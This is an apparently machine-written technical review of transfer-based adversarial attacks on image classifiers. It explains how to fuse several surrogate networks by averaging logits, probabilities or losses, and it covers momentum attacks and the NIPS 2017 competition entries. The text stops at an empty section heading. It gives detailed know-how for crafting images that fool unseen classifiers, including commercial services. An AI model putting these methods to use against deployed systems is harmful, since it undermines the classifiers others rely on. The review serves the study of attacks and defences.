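# Combining several surrogate classifiers in one adversarial attack: averaging logits, probabilities or losses, and handling conflicting gradients

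## How an attack built on several known classifiers works

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "dogsled" or "pug". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but the image classifier AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper as an ostrich.

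They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled a second network with a different number of layers, or one trained on different pictures. On handwritten digits, images altered against a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as large never did, and noise more than four times as large did so only 5% of the time. This effect, called transfer, gives an attacker a way to fool a classifier whose internals they cannot see.

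Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used the effect to build an attack. They trained a substitute model, crafted adversarial examples against it, and sent them to the victim, the unseen classifier under attack. With 800 queries to each victim, they made commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google err on 96.19% and 88.94% of their adversarial examples. Later papers mostly use "surrogate" for a classifier that the attacker has in full and can compute gradients on. Most attacks that use several surrogates need no queries. The attacker downloads a few public classifiers, crafts one image against all of them, and only then tries it on the victim. Fusion is the step that combines the surrogates into a single objective.

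An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks transfer far less easily from one classifier to another. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered 100 photographs to fool one network at a time, then tested them on four others. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images fooled the other network, depending on the pair. Only 0% to 4% of the targeted images produced the chosen label.

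The attacker also needs a limit on the change, or they could simply substitute a different picture. Most of these papers let each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most ε = 16 (written 16/255 where pixel values run from 0 to 1). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) chose that limit in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Liu and colleagues instead measured the root mean square change over all pixels, which was about 23 for their single-network images. That measure can't exceed 16 when no value changes by more than 16, so their attacks allowed larger changes than most later ones, and the success rates are not directly comparable.

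### From image to objective

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$, and $K$ surrogates numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$. Surrogate $k$ first computes one raw score for each possible class. These scores are its logits, $l_k(x)$. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities $p_k(x)$ that are positive and sum to 1. For class $c$, with $j$ running over all classes,

$$p_{k,c}(x) = \frac{e^{\,l_{k,c}(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\,l_{k,j}(x)}}.$$

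The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label, $J_k(x,y) = -\log p_{k,y}(x)$. Some papers write it as $-\mathbf{1}_y \cdot \log p_k(x)$, where $\mathbf{1}_y$ is a vector with a 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are three classes and the logits are 4, 2 and 0, with the true class first. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the loss is 0.14. If an attack lowers the first logit to 2 and raises the second to 3, the true class's probability falls to 0.26, the loss rises to 1.35, and the classifier predicts the second class.

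With several surrogates the attack also needs weights $w_k \ge 0$ that sum to 1, usually $1/K$ each. The path from image to objective is then

$$x \;\to\; \text{logits } l_k(x) \;\to\; \text{probabilities } p_k(x) \;\to\; \text{losses } J_k(x,y) \;\to\; \text{one objective } J(x,y),$$

and an attack can take its weighted average at the logits, at the probabilities or at the losses before it carries on to $J$.

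### One step, many steps, and steps with a memory

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the image within the cap that makes the loss $J$ as large as possible. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ gives, for each colour value of each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Because the attacker has full access to the surrogates, they can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass through each network.

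The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses the gradient once. It throws away the size of each number, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by the full allowance in that direction:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

To explain why such a crude step works, Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input's change stays the same, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions cancel on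 average. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

A real network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide once the image has moved. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{*}_t, y)) \,\}, \qquad x^{*}_0 = x.$$

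If a step leaves a pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from the original, the clipping moves it back to exactly $\epsilon$ away. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the method, changed each value by 1 per step and took 20 steps at $\epsilon = 16$. Ten steps of 1.6 later became common for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack runs the same loop but replaces $y$ with the chosen label $y^{*}$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss on $y^{*}$.

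Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, gave the loop a memory. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum $g$ of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{*}_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{*}_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = x^{*}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Raw gradients vary in size from step to step, and dividing each one by the sum of its absolute values puts them on one scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. At $\mu = 0$ the method is plain I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$, the value that gave the best transfer in their tests, every past gradient counts in full. If a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are +5, −1 and +4 in some small unit, I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again, for a net change of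 one step up. With $\mu = 1$ the running sum is 5, then 4, then 8, so the pixel moves up all three times.

The table gives success rates in percent for untargeted attacks crafted on a single surrogate at ε = 16. The first two columns of figures are from Dong and colleagues. The last three are from a re-run by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review that tests more than a hundred attacks under shared settings. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than the other four, which are convolutional.

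| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 (victim) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (victim) | ViT (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

### Why more steps can transfer less

I-FGSM fools its own surrogate almost every time, but it fools every victim in the table less often than a single-step attack does. The usual explanation is that it overfits to the surrogate. Networks trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, but the boundaries differ in detail, and an attack that follows one network's gradient closely enough ends up exploiting those details. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along two directions in pixel space and mapped the label that each of five networks gave at every point. The region that VGG-16 labelled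 correctly contained a small hole where it was wrong. The other four networks had no hole there, so an image in that hole fools only VGG-16.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on Inception v3 by varying the number of steps from 1 to 10. As the steps increased, I-FGSM's success on the other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They also found that successive MI-FGSM updates point in more similar directions, and argued that this helps the image escape poor local maxima where I-FGSM would get stuck. They suggested that steadier updates also produce a larger total change within the same cap, which could by itself help the attack transfer. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

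How much worse iterative attacks transfer also depends on which images are counted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, crafted images on one Inception v3 network and tested them on a second copy trained from a different random start. Among images that fooled the first copy, 56% of the FGSM images also fooled the second, against 46% for I-FGSM. When they counted every crafted image, the error rates on the second copy were 52% and 51%. FGSM fails more often on its own surrogate, so excluding those failures makes it look better by comparison. They suggested that I-FGSM may transfer less well because it overfits to one network's parameters, but did not investigate this.

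### Why use several surrogates

An adversarial image can fit one network's peculiarities, and an obvious remedy is to optimize it against several networks at once. Liu and colleagues hypothesized in 2016 that an image that stays adversarial for multiple models is more likely to transfer to another. Exploiting a weakness specific to VGG-16 does not raise the loss of a ResNet, so an objective containing both gives the attacker less reason to stop there. But in the same paper, the gradients of the five networks at the same image were almost at right angles to each other, so the best direction for one network did little against the next. The hypothesis was still plausible because the boundaries of the regions where the networks gave the correct label lined up well. Much of the later work on fusion is about extracting the shared part of gradients that agree so little.

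Dong and colleagues compared crafting an adversarial example to training a model, an analogy most later papers have adopted. The pixel changes correspond to the model's weights, the surrogates to the training data, and transfer to an unseen victim model to good performance on new data. On this view, adding surrogates helps for the same reason that more training data does, and techniques that help a model generalise, such as momentum, are worth trying when crafting adversarial images.

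Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the analogy formal in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. For an altered image $x'$, they compare the average loss over the $K$ surrogates, $L_E(x')$, which the attacker can compute, with the expected loss over all the classifiers that training might have produced, $L_P(x')$, which the attacker cannot. Their transferability error is how much lower $L_P$ is at the image the attacker finds, $x^{*}$, than at the best image within the cap, the one with the highest $L_P$. This error is at most twice the largest gap between $L_E$ and $L_P$. Since $x^{*}$ maximises $L_E$, the best image can have a higher $L_P$ only because $L_E$ differs from $L_P$ at one or both images, and each difference is no larger than that gap. For simple fully connected networks, one term in their bound on the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so going from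 4 surrogates to 16 halves that term.

They also consider disagreement among the classifiers useful. With a squared-error loss, $L_P$ equals the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions around that average, so for a given average prediction, more varied predictions mean a higher expected loss. They warn that an attacker cannot maximize both terms at once.

The theory assumes that the surrogates and the victim come from the same population of classifiers. A victim with a different design, or one trained to resist attack, is more like new data of a kind missing from the training set, so the bound gives little information about it. The formal version averages losses, so it gives no reason to prefer this to averaging logits or probabilities.

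### The held-out test

Papers need a stand-in for the unseen victim, and Liu and colleagues supplied the design that much of the field uses. From a set of classifiers they set one aside, crafted images against the rest, and measured success on the one left out. Then they repeated this with each classifier in turn. The black-box success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool a victim not used in making them:

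$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of adversarial examples } x^{*} \text{ with } f(x^{*}) \neq y}{\text{number of adversarial examples}},$$

where $f(x^{*})$ is the victim's label. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x^{*}) = y^{*}$. Liu and colleagues reported the victim's remaining accuracy for untargeted attacks, so in their tables a low figure is a win for the attacker. They used only photographs that all five networks had labelled correctly beforehand, since otherwise the victim's ordinary mistakes would count as successes.

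Dong and colleagues tested the effect of adding surrogates with four networks and 1,000 images. With Inception v3 as the victim, MI-FGSM succeeded on 53.6% of images crafted on ResNet-152 alone, 65.6% on Inception v4 alone and 69.8% on Inception-ResNet v2 alone. Crafting on all three together, with averaged logits, raised the success rate to 87.9%. Two of those three surrogates come from the same Inception line as the victim. When ResNet-152 was the victim and all three surrogates came from the Inception line, the success rate was 69.6%.

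An attack's score on its own surrogates is almost no guide to how well it transfers, but a summary average can include it. In Wang and colleagues' table of single-surrogate attacks, the average column includes ResNet-50, the model on which they crafted the images. MI-FGSM averages 38.3% in that column and FGSM 30.3%, a lead of 8 points. Over the twelve true victims, five of which are defences, the averages are 33.1% and 28.7%, and the lead shrinks to about 4.5 points.

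## From averaging probabilities to averaging logits, 2016 to 2018

The attack that Liu and colleagues built in 2016 treats several surrogates as one classifier. It averages the surrogates' probabilities and takes the cross-entropy of the average. For a targeted attack with chosen label $y^{*}$, the attacker looks for the image $x^{*}$ that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_{k,y^{*}}(x^{*})\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x^{*}),$$

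where $d$ measures how far the image has moved from the original and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. The untargeted version lowers the averaged probability of the true label instead. Liu and colleagues gave all surrogates equal weights.

Their actual procedure differed from this formula. They set $\lambda$ to 0 in all these experiments because they found that the optimizer stayed near the original image anyway. The objective therefore didn't limit the size of the change, which depended on the learning rate. They used Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a pixel moves by roughly the learning rate at each step whether the raw gradient is large or tiny. At each of 100 steps, they computed one Adam update per surrogate, added the four updates and applied the sum to the image.

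That sum is not the gradient of the stated objective. The gradient of the logarithm of an average gives some surrogates more weight than others. Adam brings each surrogate's update to about the same size before the addition, so every surrogate has about the same influence at every step, whatever probability it currently assigns to the chosen label. If each update came from that surrogate's own loss, which is the natural reading of Liu and colleagues' description, the procedure is closer to averaging losses than to averaging probabilities. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, the first version of their momentum paper, credit Liu and colleagues with averaging probabilities, which matches the formula. Other papers credit them with averaging losses, which is closer to the procedure.

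### Targeted labels that transfer

Liu and colleagues used ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each of their 100 photographs, they hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They held out each of the five networks in turn and crafted images on the other four. The table compares their ensemble results with the single-surrogate ones. Each range covers the four possible single surrogates, and the figures in brackets are the approximate root mean square change per pixel value.

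| Victim | Targeted, one surrogate (23) | Targeted, one surrogate (31) | Targeted, four surrogates (30) | Untargeted, one surrogate (23) | Untargeted, four surrogates (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 1–5% | 38% | 61–81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 1–2% | 43% | 62–87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 0–2% | 46% | 66–83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 1–2% | 24% | 79–81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 0–1% | 11% | 82–95% | 95% |

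In the main comparison for targeted attacks, the ensemble images differ more from the originals than the single-surrogate images do. Liu and colleagues also ran the single-surrogate attack with a larger learning rate, which raised the change to about 31, and the chosen label still appeared at most 5% of the time. So the larger change doesn't explain the ensemble's rates of 11% to 46%. In the untargeted comparison, the ensemble changed the images less than the single surrogate did, 17 against 23, and did at least as well on every victim.

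The spread among victims matters as much as the average. When a ResNet is the victim, the other two ResNets are among the surrogates, and the targeted success rate is at least 38%. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet have no similar model among the surrogates, and their rates are 24% and 11%, measured on 100 images. *On Success and Simplicity* (2020), which re-examined targeted transfer, added an ensemble test in which the models have little in common, and concluded that the easier scenarios commonly used can give misleading comparisons between attacks.

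The ensemble images did not always fool their own surrogates. Between 63% and 99% of them produced the chosen label, depending on the surrogate and on which network was held out, whereas a targeted image crafted on one network always fooled that network. Liu and colleagues suggested that nothing in the ensemble objective directly pushes any individual surrogate towards the label. Their formula does have this property. If three surrogates give the chosen label a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the averaged probability is 0.68 and the loss is only 0.39, even though one surrogate is not fooled at all. Averaging the four losses instead would give 1.81. But the explanation fits their procedure less well. If each surrogate contributed an Adam update from its own loss, each one was pushed directly, and the failures more likely came from four updates that pulled the image in different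 directions.

One-step attacks gained much less from the ensemble. In untargeted attacks with four surrogates and a change of 17, a single step along the gradient fooled the held-out network on 77% to 81% of images, compared with 94% to 100% for the 100-step attack. Targeted one-step attacks succeeded on 0% or 1% of images, even at a change of about 31. A single step can only reach points on one line through the original image, and networks assign few different labels along that line. In the map that showed the hole in VGG-16's region, no network assigned more than 21 of its 1,000 possible labels.

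### Gradients at right angles

To see how far the surrogates agree, Liu and colleagues computed the gradient of each network's loss for each image and measured the angle between the gradients of every pair. The cosine of that angle is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Averaged over the images, the cosines were:

| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
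|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even two ResNets that differ only in depth have nearly orthogonal gradients. However, all the average cosines are positive, while random directions would average zero. In a space with as many dimensions as a 224 by 224 colour image, the cosine of two random directions is typically only about 0.003 from zero. The networks therefore seem to share a component that makes up a very small part of each gradient. An average near zero can also hide images on which two gradients point against each other, and Liu and colleagues did not report the spread.

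They thought that near-orthogonality might explain why one step on the ensemble failed to fool some of its own surrogates. They reasoned that the ensemble's gradient would be almost perpendicular to each surrogate's gradient, so the image would have to move a long way before any surrogate erred. But if the gradients have similar lengths, the angles are smaller than that. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2, and the cosine between this sum and each of the four is 1/2, an angle of 60 degrees. A step along the sum therefore raises each surrogate's loss about half as fast as a step of equal length along that surrogate's own gradient. Only a surrogate whose gradient is much shorter than the others would be nearly perpendicular to the sum.

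The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much averaging improves alignment with the victim's gradient. If the victim's gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with each of four perpendicular surrogate gradients, its cosine with their sum is 4 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.04. Averaging four surrogates therefore doubles the alignment, and averaging 16 would quadruple it, but only to 0.08. Agreement between gradients at the original image can hardly explain a rise in targeted success from a few per cent to 46%.

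Liu and colleagues looked for the rest of the explanation further from the original image. They took the targeted image crafted on the four networks other than ResNet-101 and drew a plane through the original photograph. One axis pointed towards the targeted image and the other in a random direction at right angles to it. Each of the four surrogates returned the target label in a region of this plane, and the four regions lined up well. ResNet-101's region was much smaller but had almost the same centre. So the networks can disagree about which way to move from the starting point and still agree roughly about where the target label lies. The plane covers only one photograph and one held-out network, so it illustrates the overlap but doesn't show how common it is.

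### A commercial classifier as the victim

The held-out networks were all trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and use its 1,000 labels. Liu and colleagues also tested Clarifai.com, a company that sold image classification as a service. They did not know its network or training data, and its labels differ from ImageNet's. They submitted 400 adversarial images, 200 crafted on VGG-16 and 200 on all the networks except ResNet-152 together. Half of each set were targeted and half untargeted.

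Most of the untargeted images fooled the service, whichever surrogates they came from. The service gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the targeted images from VGG-16 and 76% of those from the ensemble. It gave labels close in meaning to the target for 2% of the targeted VGG-16 images and 18% of the targeted ensemble images. For the altered pug image with the target "sea lion", the labels included "sea seal", "ocean" and "head". For a viaduct image with the target "window screen", they included "window" and "wall".

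Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether a returned label was close to the target, so they may have counted some loose matches. They also changed the ensemble images more than the VGG-16 images, by about 31 against 24, and did not repeat the control with equal-sized changes. On the five public networks, that control removed almost none of the ensemble's advantage, so the gap between 2% and 18% is probably mostly real.

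### Three places to average

Dong and colleagues turned the choice of where to average into an experiment. They wrote down an objective for each of the three places. The first averages the logits and then computes one set of probabilities and one loss:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad J_{\text{logits}}(x,y) = -\mathbf{1}_y \cdot \log\big(\mathrm{softmax}(l(x))\big).$$

Averaging the probabilities, as in the formula of Liu and colleagues, gives

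$$J_{\text{probabilities}}(x,y) = -\mathbf{1}_y \cdot \log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(x)\Big),$$

and averaging the losses gives

$$J_{\text{losses}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_k(x,y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbf{1}_y \cdot \log p_k(x).$$

The three objectives have different values at the same image. Suppose the two sets of logits in the earlier three-class example, (4, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0), come from two surrogates. The true class then has probabilities of 0.87 and 0.26, and the losses are 0.14 and 1.35. With equal weights, the averaged logits are (3, 2.5, 0), which give the true class a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 0.50. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.56 and a loss of 0.57. Averaging the losses gives 0.75. The size of the objective doesn't affect an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, but the three gradients, which the next section derives, also point in different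 directions.

Dong and colleagues tested each way of averaging with FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on 1,000 images that all the networks had classified correctly. They attacked three networks at a time, each with a weight of 1/3, and measured success on a held-out network. The cap was ε = 16, and the iterative attacks ran for 10 steps. The 87.9% and 69.6% given earlier for averaged logits come from this experiment. The table gives the success rates in percent for MI-FGSM. The last column instead shows averaged logits with I-FGSM, which has no momentum.

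| Victim | Logits | Probabilities | Losses | Logits, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| Inception v4 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 43.5 |
| Mean | 78.8 | 75.4 | 72.6 | 57.8 |

Averaging logits beat averaging losses by a mean of 6.2 points and averaging probabilities by 3.4. Momentum made a far larger difference, adding 21 points with logits and 23 to 25 with the other two methods. An attacker who averaged losses with momentum would have done 15 points better than one who averaged logits without it. The choice of victim model also mattered more than the averaging method, since averaged logits scored 18 points higher on Inception v3 than on ResNet-152.

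A success rate of 70% on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so a lead of 2.6 points on a single victim would be weak evidence. The lead is more convincing because averaged logits came first on all four victims under all three attacks, although these 12 comparisons share the same images and the same few networks and so are far from independent. The lead over probabilities was 2.7 points with FGSM and 7.0 with I-FGSM, and the lead over losses was 3.2 and 7.9. With ResNet-152 held out, averaged probabilities fooled the surrogates slightly more often than averaged logits under both iterative attacks, for example 99.8% against 99.6% with MI-FGSM, so Dong and colleagues were not quite right to call logits consistently better on the surrogates as well.

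The order of the other two is less settled. In the published table, averaged probabilities are ahead of averaged losses by 2.8 points with MI-FGSM, by less than 1 point with I-FGSM and by half a point with FGSM. The first version of the paper had a different design, with eight surrogates and two victims, VGG-16 and DenseNet. Four of the surrogates were adversarially trained, which means that their developers had mixed adversarial examples into the training data to make them harder to fool. Three steps of I-FGSM gave these error rates in percent:

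| Victim | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet | 65.3 | 57.4 | 63.4 |

Here averaging losses worked best on one victim and averaging logits on the other, each by less than 2 points, while averaging probabilities trailed by at least 5 points. With one step of FGSM on the same networks, averaging logits worked best on both victims and averaging losses worst. Logits were thus a good choice in both of the team's experiments, but the better alternative was losses in one and probabilities in the other.

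### The reason for preferring logits

Dong's team explained the logit result in a single published sentence, which also appears in the report on a competition the team won. The team wrote that "logits capture the logarithm relationships between the probability predictions", so fusing logits combines the fine detail of every network's output and exposes each network's weaknesses more easily.

The first half of that is a mathematical fact. Within one network, the difference between the logits of two classes is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Averaging logits therefore averages these log ratios, and the combined probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities:

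$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)_c \;\propto\; \prod_k p_{k,c}(x)^{w_k}.$$

Suppose there are only two classes, and one surrogate assigns "dog" 100 times the probability of "cat", while another assigns them equal probability. Averaging the logits makes "dog" 10 times as likely as "cat", while averaging the probabilities makes it about 3 times as likely. The logit average preserves more of the first surrogate's confidence because softmax compresses all odds above 99:1 into probabilities between 99% and 100%.

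This does not imply that the resulting image will fool another network. The sentence gives a reason to think that averaged logits carry more information, but it is only an assumption that more information makes a better attack. The experiment does not test that assumption, because moving the average changes each surrogate's weight in the gradient as well as the amount of detail in the output. The first version of the paper had relied on that weighting, and argued with a diagram of two decision boundaries that averaged logits treat the surrogates more equally.

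Dong and colleagues compared all three methods only for untargeted attacks on ordinarily trained networks. For harder problems they used only logits. From a set of seven networks, they held out each of the three adversarially trained ones in turn and attacked the other six for 20 steps. MI-FGSM fooled the held-out networks on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of images, about twice as often as I-FGSM. For targeted attacks they raised the cap to ε = 48, three times the usual limit. Ordinarily trained victims then predicted the chosen label on 11.4% to 17.6% of images, and adversarially trained victims on less than 1%. Neither experiment shows whether averaging probabilities or losses would have worked better or worse.

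### Hand-set weights at the NIPS 2017 competition

The team was able to test the method on other people's models in a contest that Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised for the 2017 edition of NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Each attack received 5,000 secret images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds to finish each batch. For each batch, the organisers randomly chose a cap of 4, 8, 12 or 16. They then ran every defence on every altered image and scored each attack by the share of these trials in which it succeeded. There were 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and the attackers could not query the defences.

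Dong's team, competing as TsAIL, won both attack tracks by applying MI-FGSM to a weighted average of logits, with weights set by hand. The untargeted entry used eight surrogates: four ordinarily trained networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet) and four adversarially trained ones. Seven of them had a weight of 1/7.25 each, or about 14%, and an early adversarially trained copy of Inception v3 had a quarter of that, about 3%. The ResNet is listed with 152 layers in the published paper but 101 in the competition report.

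For the targeted entry the weights depended on the cap:

| Surrogate | Cap below 8 | Cap of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1/3 | 4/11 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with help from two other networks | – | 1/11 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with help from three other networks | – | 1/11 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained with help from other networks | 2/3 | 4/11 |
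| Number of steps | 40 | 20 |

The team also replaced the sign in the update with a rough measure of size. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation, added it to the running sum, rounded the sum to whole numbers and clipped the result to between −2 and 2, so a pixel could move by zero, one or two units per step in either direction.

The team chose these targeted weights by guessing which networks the defenders would use. It reported seeing no transfer of targeted images to unseen networks, so it aimed the entry at public, commonly used ones. The entry scored 0.402, against 0.200 for the organisers' best baseline, probably because many defences were built on those networks. The team published no comparison of its hand-set weights with equal weights for either entry, so we can't tell from the contest how much the weighting helped.

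The contest also provides little evidence on whether averaging logits works better than averaging losses. The runner-up in both attack tracks, Sangxia Huang, averaged losses with equal weights. In the untargeted track, his entry scored 0.777 to TsAIL's 0.782. Huang's attack fooled even the most resistant defence on 34% of images, while TsAIL's lowest rate against any defence was 14%. The two attacks differed in too many other ways for these numbers to isolate the effect of the fusion method. Huang used no momentum, chose a different set of surrogates and, in the untargeted entry, computed each gradient on randomly rotated, scaled or otherwise warped copies of the image. He also noticed that surrogates without defences were usually fooled within three or four steps, and that keeping them in the ensemble longer brought little benefit. He therefore chose by trial and error which surrogates to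 use at each step.

The third-placed team in the targeted track, FatFingers, argued explicitly for losses over probabilities. In the averaged-probability objective, all the surrogates sit inside one logarithm, and the team found the result hard to optimise. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_{k,y^{*}}(x)\Big) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_{k,y^{*}}(x),$$

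so the averaged loss is an upper bound on the objective of Liu and colleagues. A targeted attack that pushes down the right-hand side forces the left-hand side below the same level, and each surrogate contributes its own separate term. In the team's tests, targeted attacks on averaged losses generally did better than attacks on averaged probabilities after the same number of steps. The guarantee does not carry over to untargeted attacks. These try to raise the loss on the true label, and pushing up an upper bound promises nothing about the quantity beneath it. That may be part of why FatFingers preferred losses to probabilities while Dong and colleagues, who compared them on untargeted attacks, found the reverse. Neither team compared the two on both kinds of attack.

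## Why the three averages give different gradients

Dong and colleagues got the best results in untargeted attacks by averaging logits, while the FatFingers team found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities in targeted ones. The gradients of the three objectives, which follow from their definitions, partly explain these results. They differ only in how hard the attack pushes on each surrogate's logits.

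The gradient that reaches the image is a sum of one term per surrogate:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\frac{\partial l_k}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top} r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{\partial J}{\partial l_k}.$$

The matrix $\partial l_k / \partial x$ contains the rate at which each logit of surrogate $k$ changes with each pixel value. It depends on the network and the current image, but not on the fusion method. The surrogate's residual $r_k$ is a vector with one entry per class, which gives the rate at which the objective changes with that class's logit. The backward pass through surrogate $k$ starts from $r_k$ and works back to the pixels, so the fusion method changes only the starting point.

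### Three residuals

With a single surrogate the cross-entropy loss is

$$J = -\log p_y = -l_y + \log \sum_c e^{\,l_c}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $l_c$ is $p_c$, so the residual is $p - \mathbf{1}_y$. If the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with the true class first, the residual is about (−0.13, 0.12, 0.02). An untargeted attack follows these signs, lowering the true class's logit and raising each of the others in proportion to the probability the surrogate assigns to that class.

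Averaging losses multiplies each surrogate's own residual by its weight:

$$r_k^{\text{losses}} = w_k\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}_y).$$

Averaging logits produces one combined set of logits and one combined set of probabilities, $q = \mathrm{softmax}(\sum_j w_j l_j)$. The loss depends on $l_k$ only through the average, where $l_k$ has the factor $w_k$, so

$$r_k^{\text{logits}} = w_k\,(q - \mathbf{1}_y).$$

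Apart from the weight, every surrogate gets the same residual, whatever its own probabilities are.

For averaged probabilities, write $P = \sum_j w_j p_{j,y}$ for the average probability on the true label. The loss is $-\log P$, and its derivative with respect to $p_{k,y}$ is $-w_k/P$. The derivative of $p_{k,y}$ with respect to the surrogate's logits is $p_{k,y}(\mathbf{1}_y - p_k)$. Multiplying the two gives

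$$r_k^{\text{probabilities}} = \frac{w_k\, p_{k,y}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_{j,y}}\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}_y).$$

The fractions in front are positive and sum to 1 over the surrogates, so averaging probabilities is the same as averaging losses with weights that change at every step. Surrogates that currently give the label a higher probability get larger weights.

For a targeted attack, $y^{*}$ replaces $y$ in all three formulas.

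The methods also differ in which wrong labels they push towards. Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and fox, and two surrogates give a picture of a dog the logits (5, 3, 0) and (5, 0, 3). An untargeted attack on averaged losses puts about 20 times as much weight on raising the first surrogate's wolf logit as on raising its fox logit, and does the reverse for the second surrogate. The averaged logits are (5, 1.5, 1.5), so an attack on them puts equal weight on raising wolf and fox in both surrogates. Once one wrong label has a higher average logit than the other, this attack pushes every surrogate mainly towards that label. That may or may not help against an unseen classifier, since an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

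### The step in an untargeted attack

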